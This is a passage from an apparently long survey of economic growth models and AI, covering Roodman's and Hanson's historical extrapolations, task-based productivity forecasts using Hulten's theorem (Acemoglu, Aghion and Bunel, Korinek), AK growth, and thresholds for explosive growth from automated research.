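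When Roodman projects the model forward from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, plus or minus 16 years. The chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the same model gives a 50 percent chance that world growth reaches 30 percent a year by 2043.

Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, but takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. In one simulation, adding natural resources that production uses up turns the explosion into a collapse. Roodman also argues that steady growth needs explaining more than acceleration does, because growth theory produces acceleration easily and steady growth almost never if output feeds back into every input, including technology and population.

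The ancient data are uncertain. The population figures for most dates before 1500 come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman set income in 10,000 BCE at subsistence level and filled most of the later gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The series therefore shows income per person falling slightly after the Black Death, when Europeans are thought to have become richer. But these errors have little effect on the projection. The oldest figures could reasonably be off by a factor of two, and adjustments at least that large move the median date only to 2043 or 2050.

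A more serious problem is that the series joins two different processes. Between 10,000 BCE and 1820, population grew 260-fold while output per person less than doubled. Since 1820, population has grown about 7-fold and output per person nearly 14-fold. The long acceleration is therefore mostly evidence about population, and falling birth rates have since broken the link between output and population. When Roodman fits the model to population alone, the median date at which it reaches infinity moves to 2175. The model fits income per person badly, with the typical simulated history reaching infinity before 6600 BCE.

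Recent growth also counts against the projection. World output grew by 4.9 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 and by 3.4 percent between 1973 and 2019. Output rose 4.6-fold in the second period, which at Roodman's value of B should have more than doubled the growth rate. With data only up to 2000, the median projected date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data made it 16 years later, 2047. Because the projected date has moved almost as fast as time has passed, it deserves little weight, though the long record is still a good reason not to treat 2 or 3 percent growth as fixed.

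### World output as a series of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divides the same history into periods of steady growth. He uses estimates of world output by DeLong (1998), with different figures for the earliest dates. In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years, while the industrial economy is heading for a doubling time of 6.3 years. His formula allows each transition between periods to be sharp or gradual. In the best fit, the change to farming is sharp, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for land, and the change to industry is gradual, perhaps because better farming released workers for factories.

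Each growth mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the last. If that happened again, the economy would double every one to three weeks. Hanson thinks such a change could come within a century, if faster growth is possible. He extrapolates from three modes, the third of which had not fully arrived, and doesn't explain what would cause the next one. One method of predicting the next transition from past modes dated it to 1976 or 1996.

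Hanson's modes fit the data much better than a smooth curve that rises to infinity, with an average error of under 2 percent compared with 10 percent. But the modes have more adjustable numbers, and Roodman's version with random shocks is more flexible than the curve Hanson rejected. Both men rely on many of the same old population estimates, so the data are not enough to show which model is right. The two models imply different warning signs. Under Roodman's, growth should speed up before it explodes. Under Hanson's, a new mode can grow quickly inside the old economy while still too small to affect the total. Scientific journals, for example, have doubled in number about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double, but most things that grow that fast slow down before they transform anything.

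### How sudden was the break?

The Industrial Revolution looks sudden on a chart of the last 12,000 years, but the people who lived through it saw much slower change. Economic historians once thought that British income per person grew by about 0.5 percent a year from 1760 to 1800 and 1.6 percent a year from 1800 to 1830. In work published between 1982 and 1992, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered these estimates to about 0.2 and 0.5 percent. Cotton and iron grew very quickly, but they were a small part of the economy, and the older estimates had given cotton too much weight.

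Average income nearly doubled over those 70 years according to the older figures, but rose by only about a quarter according to the revised ones. That growth was slow enough for a bad harvest or a war to mask it for years at a time. Growth of around 2 percent a year came later. The change was therefore abrupt compared with the millennia of history before it, but gradual over a person's lifetime. It took far longer than the decade or so within which a shift would count as sudden.

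The Industrial Revolution looks faster when measured against the economy of the time than in calendar years. The world growth rate was about ten times higher in the decades after 1870 than in the two centuries before 1700. The 170 years between those periods were less than half the time output had previously taken to double. Output now doubles in about 19 years, so an equally fast transition by that measure would take about nine years. Nobody has shown that the length of a transition depends on the doubling time in this way, and people do not retrain or replace buildings 20 times faster than they did in 1700. Still, the slow pace of the Industrial Revolution in calendar years is weak evidence that another transition would also take a century.

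### Dating a break in advance

These models explain how an economy can move from one growth regime to another, but no one in 1700 could have used them to predict when that would happen. Hansen and colleagues chose the productivity of the Solow technology so that English firms in the model would first adopt it in 1745. Until then, that productivity affects nothing else in the model, so no record of wages, output or population could have shown how close the technology was to becoming profitable.

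In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman tests the model by fitting it only to data up to 1700 and projecting forward. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Even when the model is fitted to the whole record, the simulated histories vary enormously. One that starts in 10,000 BCE takes off by 3000 BCE, while others still have not taken off by 5000 CE. In a separate simulation without randomness, two economies start with technology, capital and skills that differ by 0.3 percent, and one explodes around 1800 while the other never takes off.

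Hanson made a similar check using data up to 1900. The preferred model gave a doubling time of 6.4 years for the industrial economy, close to the 6.3 years from the full record, but it placed the main transition in 2060 instead of 2020. An economist could therefore have estimated the new economy's growth rate correctly and still been wrong by decades about when it would arrive.

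## Forecasts that add up cost savings task by task

Economists forecasting AI's effect on productivity over the next ten years often work from cost savings rather than the theory of long-run growth. They estimate which tasks AI will make cheaper, and by how much, then add up the results. The best-known forecast of this kind is a total gain of less than 1 percent over the decade. Other economists have put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large.

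### Hulten's theorem

The formula rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a country spends 2 percent of its income on contract reviews, and new software makes each review 10 percent cheaper. The same reviews now take up 0.2 percent less of the country's resources, which can go into producing something else, so TFP rises by about 0.2 percent. For any small improvement,

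gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy × cost saving

Cheaper reviews will also lead firms to order more of them, and some lawyers will move to other work. If the saving is small, a forecaster can ignore these responses and doesn't need to know any elasticity of substitution. Firms in a competitive economy have already spread their spending so that the last dollar earns about the same everywhere, and moving a few dollars from one use to another gains almost nothing. But the theorem requires markets to work efficiently, because otherwise spending on something is a poor guide to what more of it would be worth.

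### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. The calculation needs four inputs, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists beside those of other forecasters. Tasks exposed to AI, meaning that it could substantially cut the time they take, make up 20 percent of the economy. Within ten years, firms find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of these. Where they use it, they save 27 percent of labour costs, and labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the value produced. The result is

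0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

In this forecast, firms use AI for 4.6 percent of the economy's work and make that work about 14 percent cheaper. Total factor productivity is 0.66 percent higher after ten years, an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year.

Acemoglu's draft of April 2024 had a total of 0.71 percent, which some writers still quote. This was higher than the later figure because the draft used a labour share of 57 percent instead of 53.5. Acemoglu also argued in the draft that the true figure was probably lower, because early experiments with AI mostly involved tasks with a clear measure of success. Much of the remaining work, such as finding the cause of a patient's cough, depends heavily on context and has no such measure for a machine to learn from. Allowing for these harder tasks brought the estimate below 0.55 percent, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics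 of AI* (2024) reported.

That blog post also had to warn readers that 0.71 percent was the total for the decade, not the gain per year. The confusion persists in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), which describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71 percent and a scenario by Anton Korinek in which the economy grows by 18 percent a year. The 25 comes from dividing a yearly rate by a ten-year total. With both figures per year, the ratio is about 250.

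### The same formula with larger inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and the draft's labour share but changed the other three inputs:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

The result is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. This is ten times Acemoglu's result, although no single change is enormous. Exposure is 3 times as high as in his calculation, the profitable share is 2.2 times as high and the saving is 1.5 times as large, and these three factors are multiplied together.

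The case for a higher profitable share is strong. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision that compared the cost of AI systems with the wages they would save, at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get any cheaper. The same study projected that the share would reach about 50 percent within ten years if costs fell by 22 percent a year, the recent rate for computing, and about 80 percent if costs halved every year. Changing this input alone to 50 percent would raise Acemoglu's total to 1.4 percent.

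The disagreement about savings is smaller. Acemoglu averaged the results of two experiments, one in which analysts became 40 percent more productive and one in which customer-service workers gained 14 percent in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel used the customer-service workers' later gain of about 25 percent and added a study in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu had left that study out because its task was narrowly defined.

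The largest change is to exposure, and it has the weakest support. The 60 percent figure comes from research on the abilities that jobs require. Two studies that looked at tasks directly found just under 20 percent. Aghion and Bunel also had to assume that 60 percent of tasks accounts for 60 percent of GDP. If exposure were 20 percent and their other inputs stayed the same, the ten-year gain would be 2.3 percent. But 20 percent may be too low for a forecast. Korinek and colleagues treat it as the low end of what experts' ratings of AI's abilities imply, and 50 percent as near the high end.

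Aghion and Bunel combine the lowest and highest values they found for each input and estimate that AI will add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also make a cruder estimate from history. If AI does as much for productivity as information technology did in the United States after 1995, growth will rise by 0.8 points a year, and if it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s, by 1.3 points. Aghion has since kept to an estimate of about 0.7 points a year over a decade, according to the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge.

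### Later estimates

Forecasts published in 2025 and 2026 still differ. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on earlier technologies. It projects that AI will raise TFP and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. This adds an average of about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth at first, and less than 0.04 in the final decades. Penn Wharton Budget Model warns that data on AI's early effects are limited and that new evidence could change the estimates significantly.

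The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gave a higher estimate of AI's effect on productivity in 2025 than in 2024, but much of the increase comes from a change of measure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 estimate that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and the 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points for labour productivity in highly exposed countries. Labour productivity is output per worker, and it usually rises more than TFP because firms also install more capital. Dividing the 2024 range by a labour share of 0.6, a rough way to allow for this, gives about 0.4 to 1 point, so only the upper end of the estimate has clearly risen.

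Researchers at Anthropic reached a higher figure. TIME reported their estimate that AI models already available could raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points and annual TFP growth by 1.1 points if adoption took a decade. The estimate relies on very large time savings, because the researchers inferred from conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, that people did tasks about five times as fast with its help. Korinek and colleagues, also writing for Anthropic, start from gains only about a quarter as large (in logarithms), in line with field trials.

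The three scenarios for 2030 also fit Hulten's formula, so they can be compared with the two forecasts from 2024. The scenarios express the saving per task in logarithms, which suit large changes better. A value of 0.80 means that the task's cost falls by 55 percent.

| | Tasks exposed | Share of those done with AI | Saving per task | Labour share | Total TFP gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
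| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years | 0.12 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years | 0.51 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years | 2.10 |

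Yearly averages don't show when the gains arrive. In the extreme scenario, most of the gain comes late, and total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 7.3 percent in the last year, compared with 1 percent without AI. TFP also understates the effect on output. GDP rises by 32 percent in that scenario, largely because investors add 56 percent to the capital stock.

### When the savings are large

Hulten's formula uses a task's share of spending before the improvement, but a large improvement changes that share. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends the formula to account for this change. When tasks are complements, the cheaper task's share shrinks, so each further improvement is worth less than the last and Hulten's formula overstates the gain. The formula understates the gain when tasks are substitutes, because the cheaper task's share grows.

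The next table shows the size of the error for a task that starts at 20 percent of spending. The share stays at 20 percent in the middle column, as in Hulten's formula, and changes in the outer columns.

| Productivity in the task | TFP gain, elasticity 0.5 | TFP gain, Hulten's formula | TFP gain, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 10% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Doubles | 13% | 15% | 20% |
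| Rises tenfold | 34% | 58% | 180% |

The tenfold improvement reduces the task's share of spending to 7 percent at the lower elasticity and raises it to 71 percent at the higher one. For a 10 percent improvement, the elasticity makes little difference.

In real economies, the correction also depends on how industries supply one another. According to an essay on this research in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, American electricity generation and Walmart have about the same sales, roughly 3 percent of GDP. Under Hulten's formula, a 10 percent change in productivity would therefore matter equally in either. Yet losing much of the electricity supply would do more damage than losing many of Walmart's stores, and it would reduce output by far more than an equally large improvement in electricity would raise it.

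Korinek and colleagues solve their model both with Hulten's formula and exactly, using an elasticity between tasks of 0.5. The correction lowers the TFP gain from 3.2 to 2.9 percent in the substantial scenario and from about 15.5 to 13.4 percent in the extreme scenario. These differences are small compared with the thirtyfold range in yearly gains between Acemoglu's forecast and the extreme scenario. If the elasticity were above one, as some estimates suggest, the correction would raise the forecasts instead.

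### What the formula takes as given

Hulten's theorem gives the value of a set of savings but doesn't predict which savings firms will make. The forecaster has to assume how many tasks AI will take over, and a forecast based on early experiments can soon be out of date. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it about 10 percent of the time on those tasks, or for 1.4 percent of all work. Acemoglu's inputs imply 4.6 percent after ten years. The two measures are not identical, and the 10 percent is a rounded guess from surveys of firms. Still, if that guess is roughly right, AI use reached almost a third of Acemoglu's ten-year figure in about two years. Unless adoption slows sharply, his figure will probably be too low.

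The formula also counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, so it leaves out the value of new products and services, such as a medical treatment that was previously impossible. Korinek and colleagues' model does let AI create new tasks for workers, but these tasks affect only how income is divided and don't themselves raise productivity.

Faster research may be a larger omission. Aghion and Bunel treat the savings in production as a temporary boost to growth that ends once the whole economy has adopted AI, whereas better research could raise the growth rate permanently. They therefore suggest their estimate may be a lower bound, but add that a few dominant firms could hold back growth by controlling the data and computing power AI needs.

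Korinek and colleagues also model research and find that it adds very little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. In their model, research budgets are a share of GDP, so when GDP is about a third larger, research is too, and ideas grow by 2.02 percent a year instead of 1.67. Over a few years, this faster growth adds little to the stock. But the model leaves out any feedback from new ideas to AI itself, so they call their result a likely lower bound. It is good evidence that larger research budgets alone would not transform growth by 2030, but weak evidence about the effects of using AI to improve AI.

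The small forecasts therefore result mainly from the numbers put into Hulten's theorem, rather than from the theorem itself. Korinek and colleagues count about 62 percent of what workers do as cognitive work. Suppose AI cut the cost of all of it to a fifth of its current level, the saving suggested by the conversations with Claude. Hulten's formula would give a TFP gain of 82 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the correct figure would be about 59 percent. If the change took ten years, TFP would grow by an extra 4.7 percent a year, even before firms added any capital.

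The method itself rules out lasting high growth, because it adds up a fixed list of savings and growth falls back once firms have made them all. Even the 59 percent gain would be a rise in the level of output spread over a decade. Growth could stay high only if new savings kept arriving, and the formula doesn't include any process that would produce them.

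## Growth when machines replace labour in production and research

A fixed list of cost savings runs out, so growth can stay high only if something keeps adding to what the economy can produce. Growth theorists have studied how machines could do this by taking over production, including the production of more machines, or by taking over the research that improves technology. In some models either change is enough for explosive growth, and the assumptions required are much weaker when both happen.

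### Production without workers

In the Solow model, extra saving raises growth only for a while, because each new machine adds less when there are no extra workers to run it. This brake disappears if capital can do every task. An investor can copy a factory that needs no staff, and the copy will produce as much as the original. Output is then proportional to capital:

Y = A × K

Here A is the yearly output of one unit of capital. If people save a share s of their income and a share d of the capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate

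g = s × A − d

If machines replace all labour in production, output can grow in proportion to capital. Economists call this the AK model, where A is output per unit of capital. Suppose capital is worth 2.5 years of output (so A is 0.4), people save 20 percent of their income, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year, which would not look unusual. Faster growth would require better machines or more saving.

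| Saving rate | Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 3% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 11% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 11% |
| 40% | 0.8 | 27% |

Unlike a burst of growth in the Solow model, the higher rates in this table don't fade. But the first row shows that even machines that can do everything won't cause explosive growth unless they pay for themselves quickly. To reach 30 percent growth with 20 percent saving, a machine would have to produce 1.75 times its own cost every year, earning it back in about seven months. Fast obsolescence makes this harder. If 20 percent of capital wore out each year, as might happen if machines lasted about five years, the highest growth rate in the table would drop from 27 to 12 percent.

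Even partial automation weakens diminishing returns to capital. Doubling capital alone raises output by 26 percent when capital's share of income is one third, by 59 percent when it is two thirds, and by 87 percent when it is nine tenths. Moll and Imas use this mechanism to generate a textbook growth explosion in a "souped-up Solow model." As capital replaces labour, diminishing returns weaken or vanish, and a shortage of workers no longer limits output. They add that growth explodes in more complex models for the same reason.

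Trammell and Korinek also find the result robust in their review of the theory. Under almost any standard assumptions, growth speeds up greatly once capital becomes a good enough substitute for labour, with an elasticity above one. The labour share falls towards zero, though wages could rise or fall. Inventors' incentives also shift towards improving machines, so A itself should start to rise. If it rose by 2 percent a year from 0.8, with 20 percent saving, growth would go from 11 percent to 14.5 percent after ten years and 27 percent after 35. Most of the sudden shift in this example comes from the initial jump, because growth accelerates slowly afterwards.

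Trammell and Korinek describe one case in which workers would still receive a share of income. Machines might be able to build more machines without help, while consumer goods and services still needed people, under a Cobb–Douglas formula that gives workers a constant share of the income from consumer goods. If capital's share were one third, capital growth of 27 percent a year would raise consumption by only 9 percent a year, and workers would keep the other two thirds of that income. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be exactly one.

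### Saving, land and the price of a robot

The saving rate is an awkward thing to hold fixed, since better machines raise the return on saving. In the usual theory, people choose how fast their consumption grows according to

growth in consumption = (return on capital − impatience) / η

where η (eta) measures how much they dislike having less now and more later. Suppose machines return 10 percent a year after wear and tear, and impatience is 2 percent. Consumption grows by 8 percent a year if η is 1, by 4 percent if it is 2 and by only 2 percent if it is 4. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, gets a similar spread from a model of automation. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), the choice between the two figures in the title depends on how saving responds.

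Trammell and Korinek show that if machines keep improving and η stays below some ceiling, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. The return on capital then rises without limit and eventually outweighs any fixed reluctance to save. This result concerns the long run, and in the first decade the response of saving could still decide whether growth reaches double digits.

Land and natural resources could also limit growth, because machines can't make more of them. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to these resources below 5 percent and see no sign that it is rising. People also use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. If the resource share stayed at 5 percent and machines did everything else, long-run growth with a constant population would equal TFP growth divided by 0.05. TFP growth of 1 percent would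 then support output growth of 20 percent, compared with 1.5 percent when capital's share is one third. But the resource share may not stay low. If the economy can't do without a resource, its share will rise as everything else becomes plentiful, and it will eventually hold growth back.

Growth could even take off without any sudden progress in machines. Suppose it is already possible to build a machine that does everything a worker does, but at a cost of 1 million dollars. Nobody builds one while workers are cheaper. As ordinary equipment accumulates, wages rise, and in the version that Trammell and Korinek give, firms start building the machines once

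capital per worker > cost of the machine × α / (1 − α)

where α is capital's share of income. With a share of one third, they start at 500,000 dollars of capital per worker. If workers had 250,000 dollars each and the figure grew by 2 percent a year, the switch would come after 35 years, and from then on extra capital could replace workers instead of needing them. The logic is the same as in Hansen and Prescott's model of the Industrial Revolution, in which a technology waits until it pays. Cheaper machines would bring the date forward, but wages would make them worth buying eventually as long as they were possible at all.

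### Five conditions

Moll and Imas accept that the theory allows for double-digit growth, but they think such growth requires five assumptions to all hold. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than shifting their spending to messy jobs, personal services or goods made from scarce materials. Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI must not bring cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain. Finally, AI has to automate research and so make technology grow explosively.

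The list is more convincing as a forecast than as a set of logical requirements. In the AK example, growth reached 27 percent a year with no further technological progress, so the fifth condition isn't strictly necessary. Trammell and Korinek point out that the first isn't necessary either if the feedback in research is strong enough. But machines that can do every task don't exist yet, and faster research is probably the most likely way to get them within the 10 to 15 years that Moll and Imas discuss.

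A list of this kind can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five conditions had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. But the conditions are not independent, since AI that could automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. Moll has bet 40,000 dollars that US growth per person will not reach 15 percent in any year through 2033, under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

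FAI is also sceptical, although it expects AI to accelerate science. Its essay criticises Davidson's 2021 study, and a later review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, for relying on the AK model even though research is becoming less productive. Falling research productivity is a serious objection to explosions that start in research, but it matters less to the AK model, where growth can continue without new kinds of machines. The AK model is more vulnerable in its assumption that capital can replace workers in everything.

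A growth explosion that started in production should show up in the data before it arrived. Trammell and Korinek report that the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of one in 2021 and didn't find them, and that an update with data to 2025 has the same result. Capital and labour were still complements, growth wasn't rising, and information technology's share of capital wasn't soaring. There was also little evidence in the supply chains for robots and computers that machines were multiplying on their own. An explosion that started in research could come with much less warning, because machines might improve greatly before they had much effect on output.

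### Why a burst of research fades

With the economy-wide estimate of φ = −2 and with λ = 1, Jones's equation for research becomes

growth rate of technology = R / A³

β (beta) here stands for the exponent on A, written earlier as 1 − φ. A one-off jump in research effort raises growth only temporarily. If machines multiplied research effort by ten overnight and it then resumed its old growth rate, technology growth would jump from 2 to 20 percent, then fall to about 6 percent after five years and 4 percent after ten. Technology would end up 2.15 times (the cube root of ten) as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

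For growth to keep accelerating, better technology has to lead to more research. At β = 3, research effort must rise eightfold each time technology doubles just to keep growth steady. Growth accelerates if research effort rises by more than that and slows if it rises by less. In Kremer's theory of the distant past, this feedback came through population growth, since better technology fed more people and more people had more ideas. Trammell and Korinek note that their model of full automation has the same form, with machines in place of people.

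Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out the modern version in 2019, for an economy in which machines do part of the work in both production and research. Matt Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?*, a 2022 explanation of their chapter, describes two opposing forces. Harder science and slower population growth could bring economic growth to a halt, while machines that invent could make it unbounded. In the version of the model that Trammell and Korinek present, the second force wins if

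ξ / (1 − α) > β

where α is capital's share in production and ξ (xi) is its share in research. The left-hand side describes what happens when technology doubles. Output and capital rise by a factor of 2^(1/(1 − α)), because higher output pays for more capital. With α at one third, this is 2.8. If machines do all the research (ξ = 1), research effort also rises by 2.8, far short of the eightfold increase needed.

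With α at two thirds, the factor is eight. On these numbers, even if machines do all of the research, growth explodes only when capital's share in production passes two thirds. If that share is 95 percent, with natural resources taking the rest, growth explodes once machines do a little over 15 percent of the research. Automating both sectors therefore has a much larger effect than automating either one alone.

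The chapter also suggests why two centuries of automation haven't made growth accelerate. Output comes from many tasks, and when machines take over some of them, people can concentrate on the rest. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and plenty of capital, output rises with the inverse square of the share of tasks left to people. Automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year then produces steady growth of about 2 percent a year, and automating 5 percent produces about 10 percent. If this is how growth has worked, it was steady because the pace of automation was steady, which doesn't show that a faster pace is impossible.

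### Machines as researchers

Automating research alone raises long-run growth much less under the economy-wide estimates. Trammell and Korinek calculate that it would raise long-run technology growth from a third to half of the population growth rate. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, technology would grow by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33. Growth could still surge before then. If software became as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years.

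At that pace, the virtual workforce would grow 2.3-fold every year. If it did all the research, technology growth would approach 32 percent a year even at β = 3, because 1.32 cubed is 2.3. This shift would be sudden but not an explosion in the mathematical sense, and it would last only while the number of chips kept growing at that rate. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2 percent of US GDP, so the expansion could continue for a long time, but not indefinitely. The calculation also depends on a rough estimate of the brain's computing power and on software that doesn't exist yet.

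The economy-wide β may also be too high for machines. It comes from human researchers, who think separately and communicate slowly, while a larger machine could work as one well-integrated system. It may also partly reflect a decline in average ability as more people went into research, whereas copies of the best AI researcher would all be equally good. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that without this decline in ability, β would be about 1.7 instead of 3 (with λ at 1).

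Other features of research could limit growth. Some experiments have to follow one another, so beyond a certain point adding researchers achieves almost nothing. Progress may also depend on what people learn by making and using things, which would tie it to the size of the economy rather than the number of virtual researchers. Competition between inventors can also slow growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which each invention has two stages and AI speeds up only one. Rivals then replace each new product sooner, so firms invest less in the other stage and growth falls.

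### The condition for an explosion

Research gets harder faster in some fields than in others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives each field its own β and lets progress in one field help research in the others. The paper's estimates of β are about 1 for AI software, 0.2 for computer hardware and 3.1 for the wider economy. Each time technology doubles, keeping up the same rate of progress takes twice as much research in software, 15 percent more in hardware and 8.6 times as much in the wider economy.

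A simplified version of their condition assumes a constant human population. The machine workforce is the number of chips, times the power of each chip, times the efficiency of the software. If machines do a share f of the work in a field of research, a 1 percent increase in the machine workforce raises research effort there by f percent and eventually raises technology by f/β percent. The better technology then increases the machine workforce again. The table gives the percentage increase through each route.

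| How a 1% larger machine workforce leads to a further increase | Size of the further increase |
|---|---|
| Better AI software | f / 1 = f |
| Better hardware | f / 0.2 = 5f |
| Better technology elsewhere, which raises output and pays for more chips | 1.5 × f / 3.1 = 0.48f |
| Machine work in ordinary production, which also raises output and pays for more chips | f |

The factor of 1.5 in the third row accounts for the capital that people add when productivity rises, assuming a capital share of one third. Growth explodes if the increases add up to more than 1 percent, because each round of growth then leads to a larger one. The same economists describe this in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (World Commerce Review) as every dollar spent on running AI eventually returning more than a dollar of output.

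If machines do the same share f of the work everywhere, the four rows add up to 7.48f, which passes 1 when f is 13 percent. Automating only software and hardware research gives 6f and a threshold of 17 percent. For hardware research alone, the threshold is 20 percent. Davidson and colleagues report these same thresholds. Automating software research alone gives f, so even complete automation only reaches the threshold for explosive growth and does not pass it.

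The thresholds are low mainly because of hardware, which accounts for 5 of the 7.48. That estimate is based on decades of progress in computer chips, all of it attributed to the industry's own researchers. If chips also benefited from discoveries in other industries, as Trammell and Korinek caution they may have, hardware research gets harder faster than the estimate implies. With a β of 0.4 for hardware, the general threshold would rise from 13 to 20 percent, and the threshold for hardware research alone would rise from 20 to 40 percent.

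Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily make growth fast. Near it, the economists say in their column, an explosion may take decades. The reason is easiest to see with a single technology whose growth rate rises in proportion to A^q. It reaches infinity after

1 / (q × starting growth rate)

years. If technology starts out growing by 20 percent a year and q is 0.05, this takes 100 years. Starting from 60 percent with q at 0.3, it takes less than six. An economy could therefore meet the condition for explosive growth and still not have a sudden shift.

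### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also run a simulation based on recent trends in AI, in which machines do all of the software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified condition, software contributes 1, hardware 0.25, technology elsewhere 0.02 and ordinary production 0.05, for a total of 1.32. Software research alone roughly reaches the threshold, so automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors is enough to push the total past it.

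The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it doesn't predict when the six years will start. It also assumes that tasks can substitute for one another fairly easily. Davidson and colleagues find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, but that condition needs separate examination.

Much depends on the software estimate. A review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which Trammell and Korinek cite, found that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than software efficiency, which suggests a β of 1 or slightly less. But the researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year. If some of the progress came from larger experiments, total research input grew faster than the number of researchers, and β is higher.

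For example, if efficiency doubled every 12 months while total research input doubled every 8, β would be 1.5. Software's contribution would then fall from 1 to 0.67, and the total would be 0.99, just too low for an explosion. A fairly small error in one uncertain number could change the forecast from a singularity within six years to a burst of growth that fades. An error in the other direction would mean a faster explosion.

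A different objection, from Ord (2026) in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is that the equations treat feedback as instantaneous. In reality, AI systems have to design, build and train a successor before it can contribute, and Ord calls the time for one such loop the generation time. Unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, only finitely many loops fit into a given period, so capability can't reach infinity at a finite date if each loop adds a finite amount, however large.

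Ord illustrates the difference with an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a chip factory needs that long to change its processes. There is then no singularity, but after three years and nine months the computers are 16 times as fast, and from then on their speed rises 16-fold every year.

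His argument is a good reason not to take the singularity in the six-year simulation literally. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a sudden shift, because growth can accelerate enormously before delays limit it. The length of the delays matters more than their existence. Making a program more efficient may take weeks, while new chip designs and factories can take years, and hardware is the field where Davidson and colleagues find the weakest diminishing returns.

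Ord also notes that many of these models measure how much work a computer can do, not how intelligent it is. A thousand copies of a mediocre researcher might never make a discovery that one brilliant researcher would. The models may therefore understate what AI systems could do if they also became more intelligent, but nobody has a good measure of intelligence to include in them.

### A model of the whole transition

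The conditions above determine whether growth will explode, and Epoch AI built GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) to simulate how it would happen. Investors in the model choose how much to spend on chips and AI research. Better AI can do more tasks, the extra output pays for more chips, and AI workers multiply much faster than human ones. According to Epoch AI, the main lesson of research on explosive growth, including Erdil and Besiroglu's review, is that an economy can exploit increasing returns to scale when labour can accumulate like capital. Growth may then pass 30 percent a year even without increasing returns.

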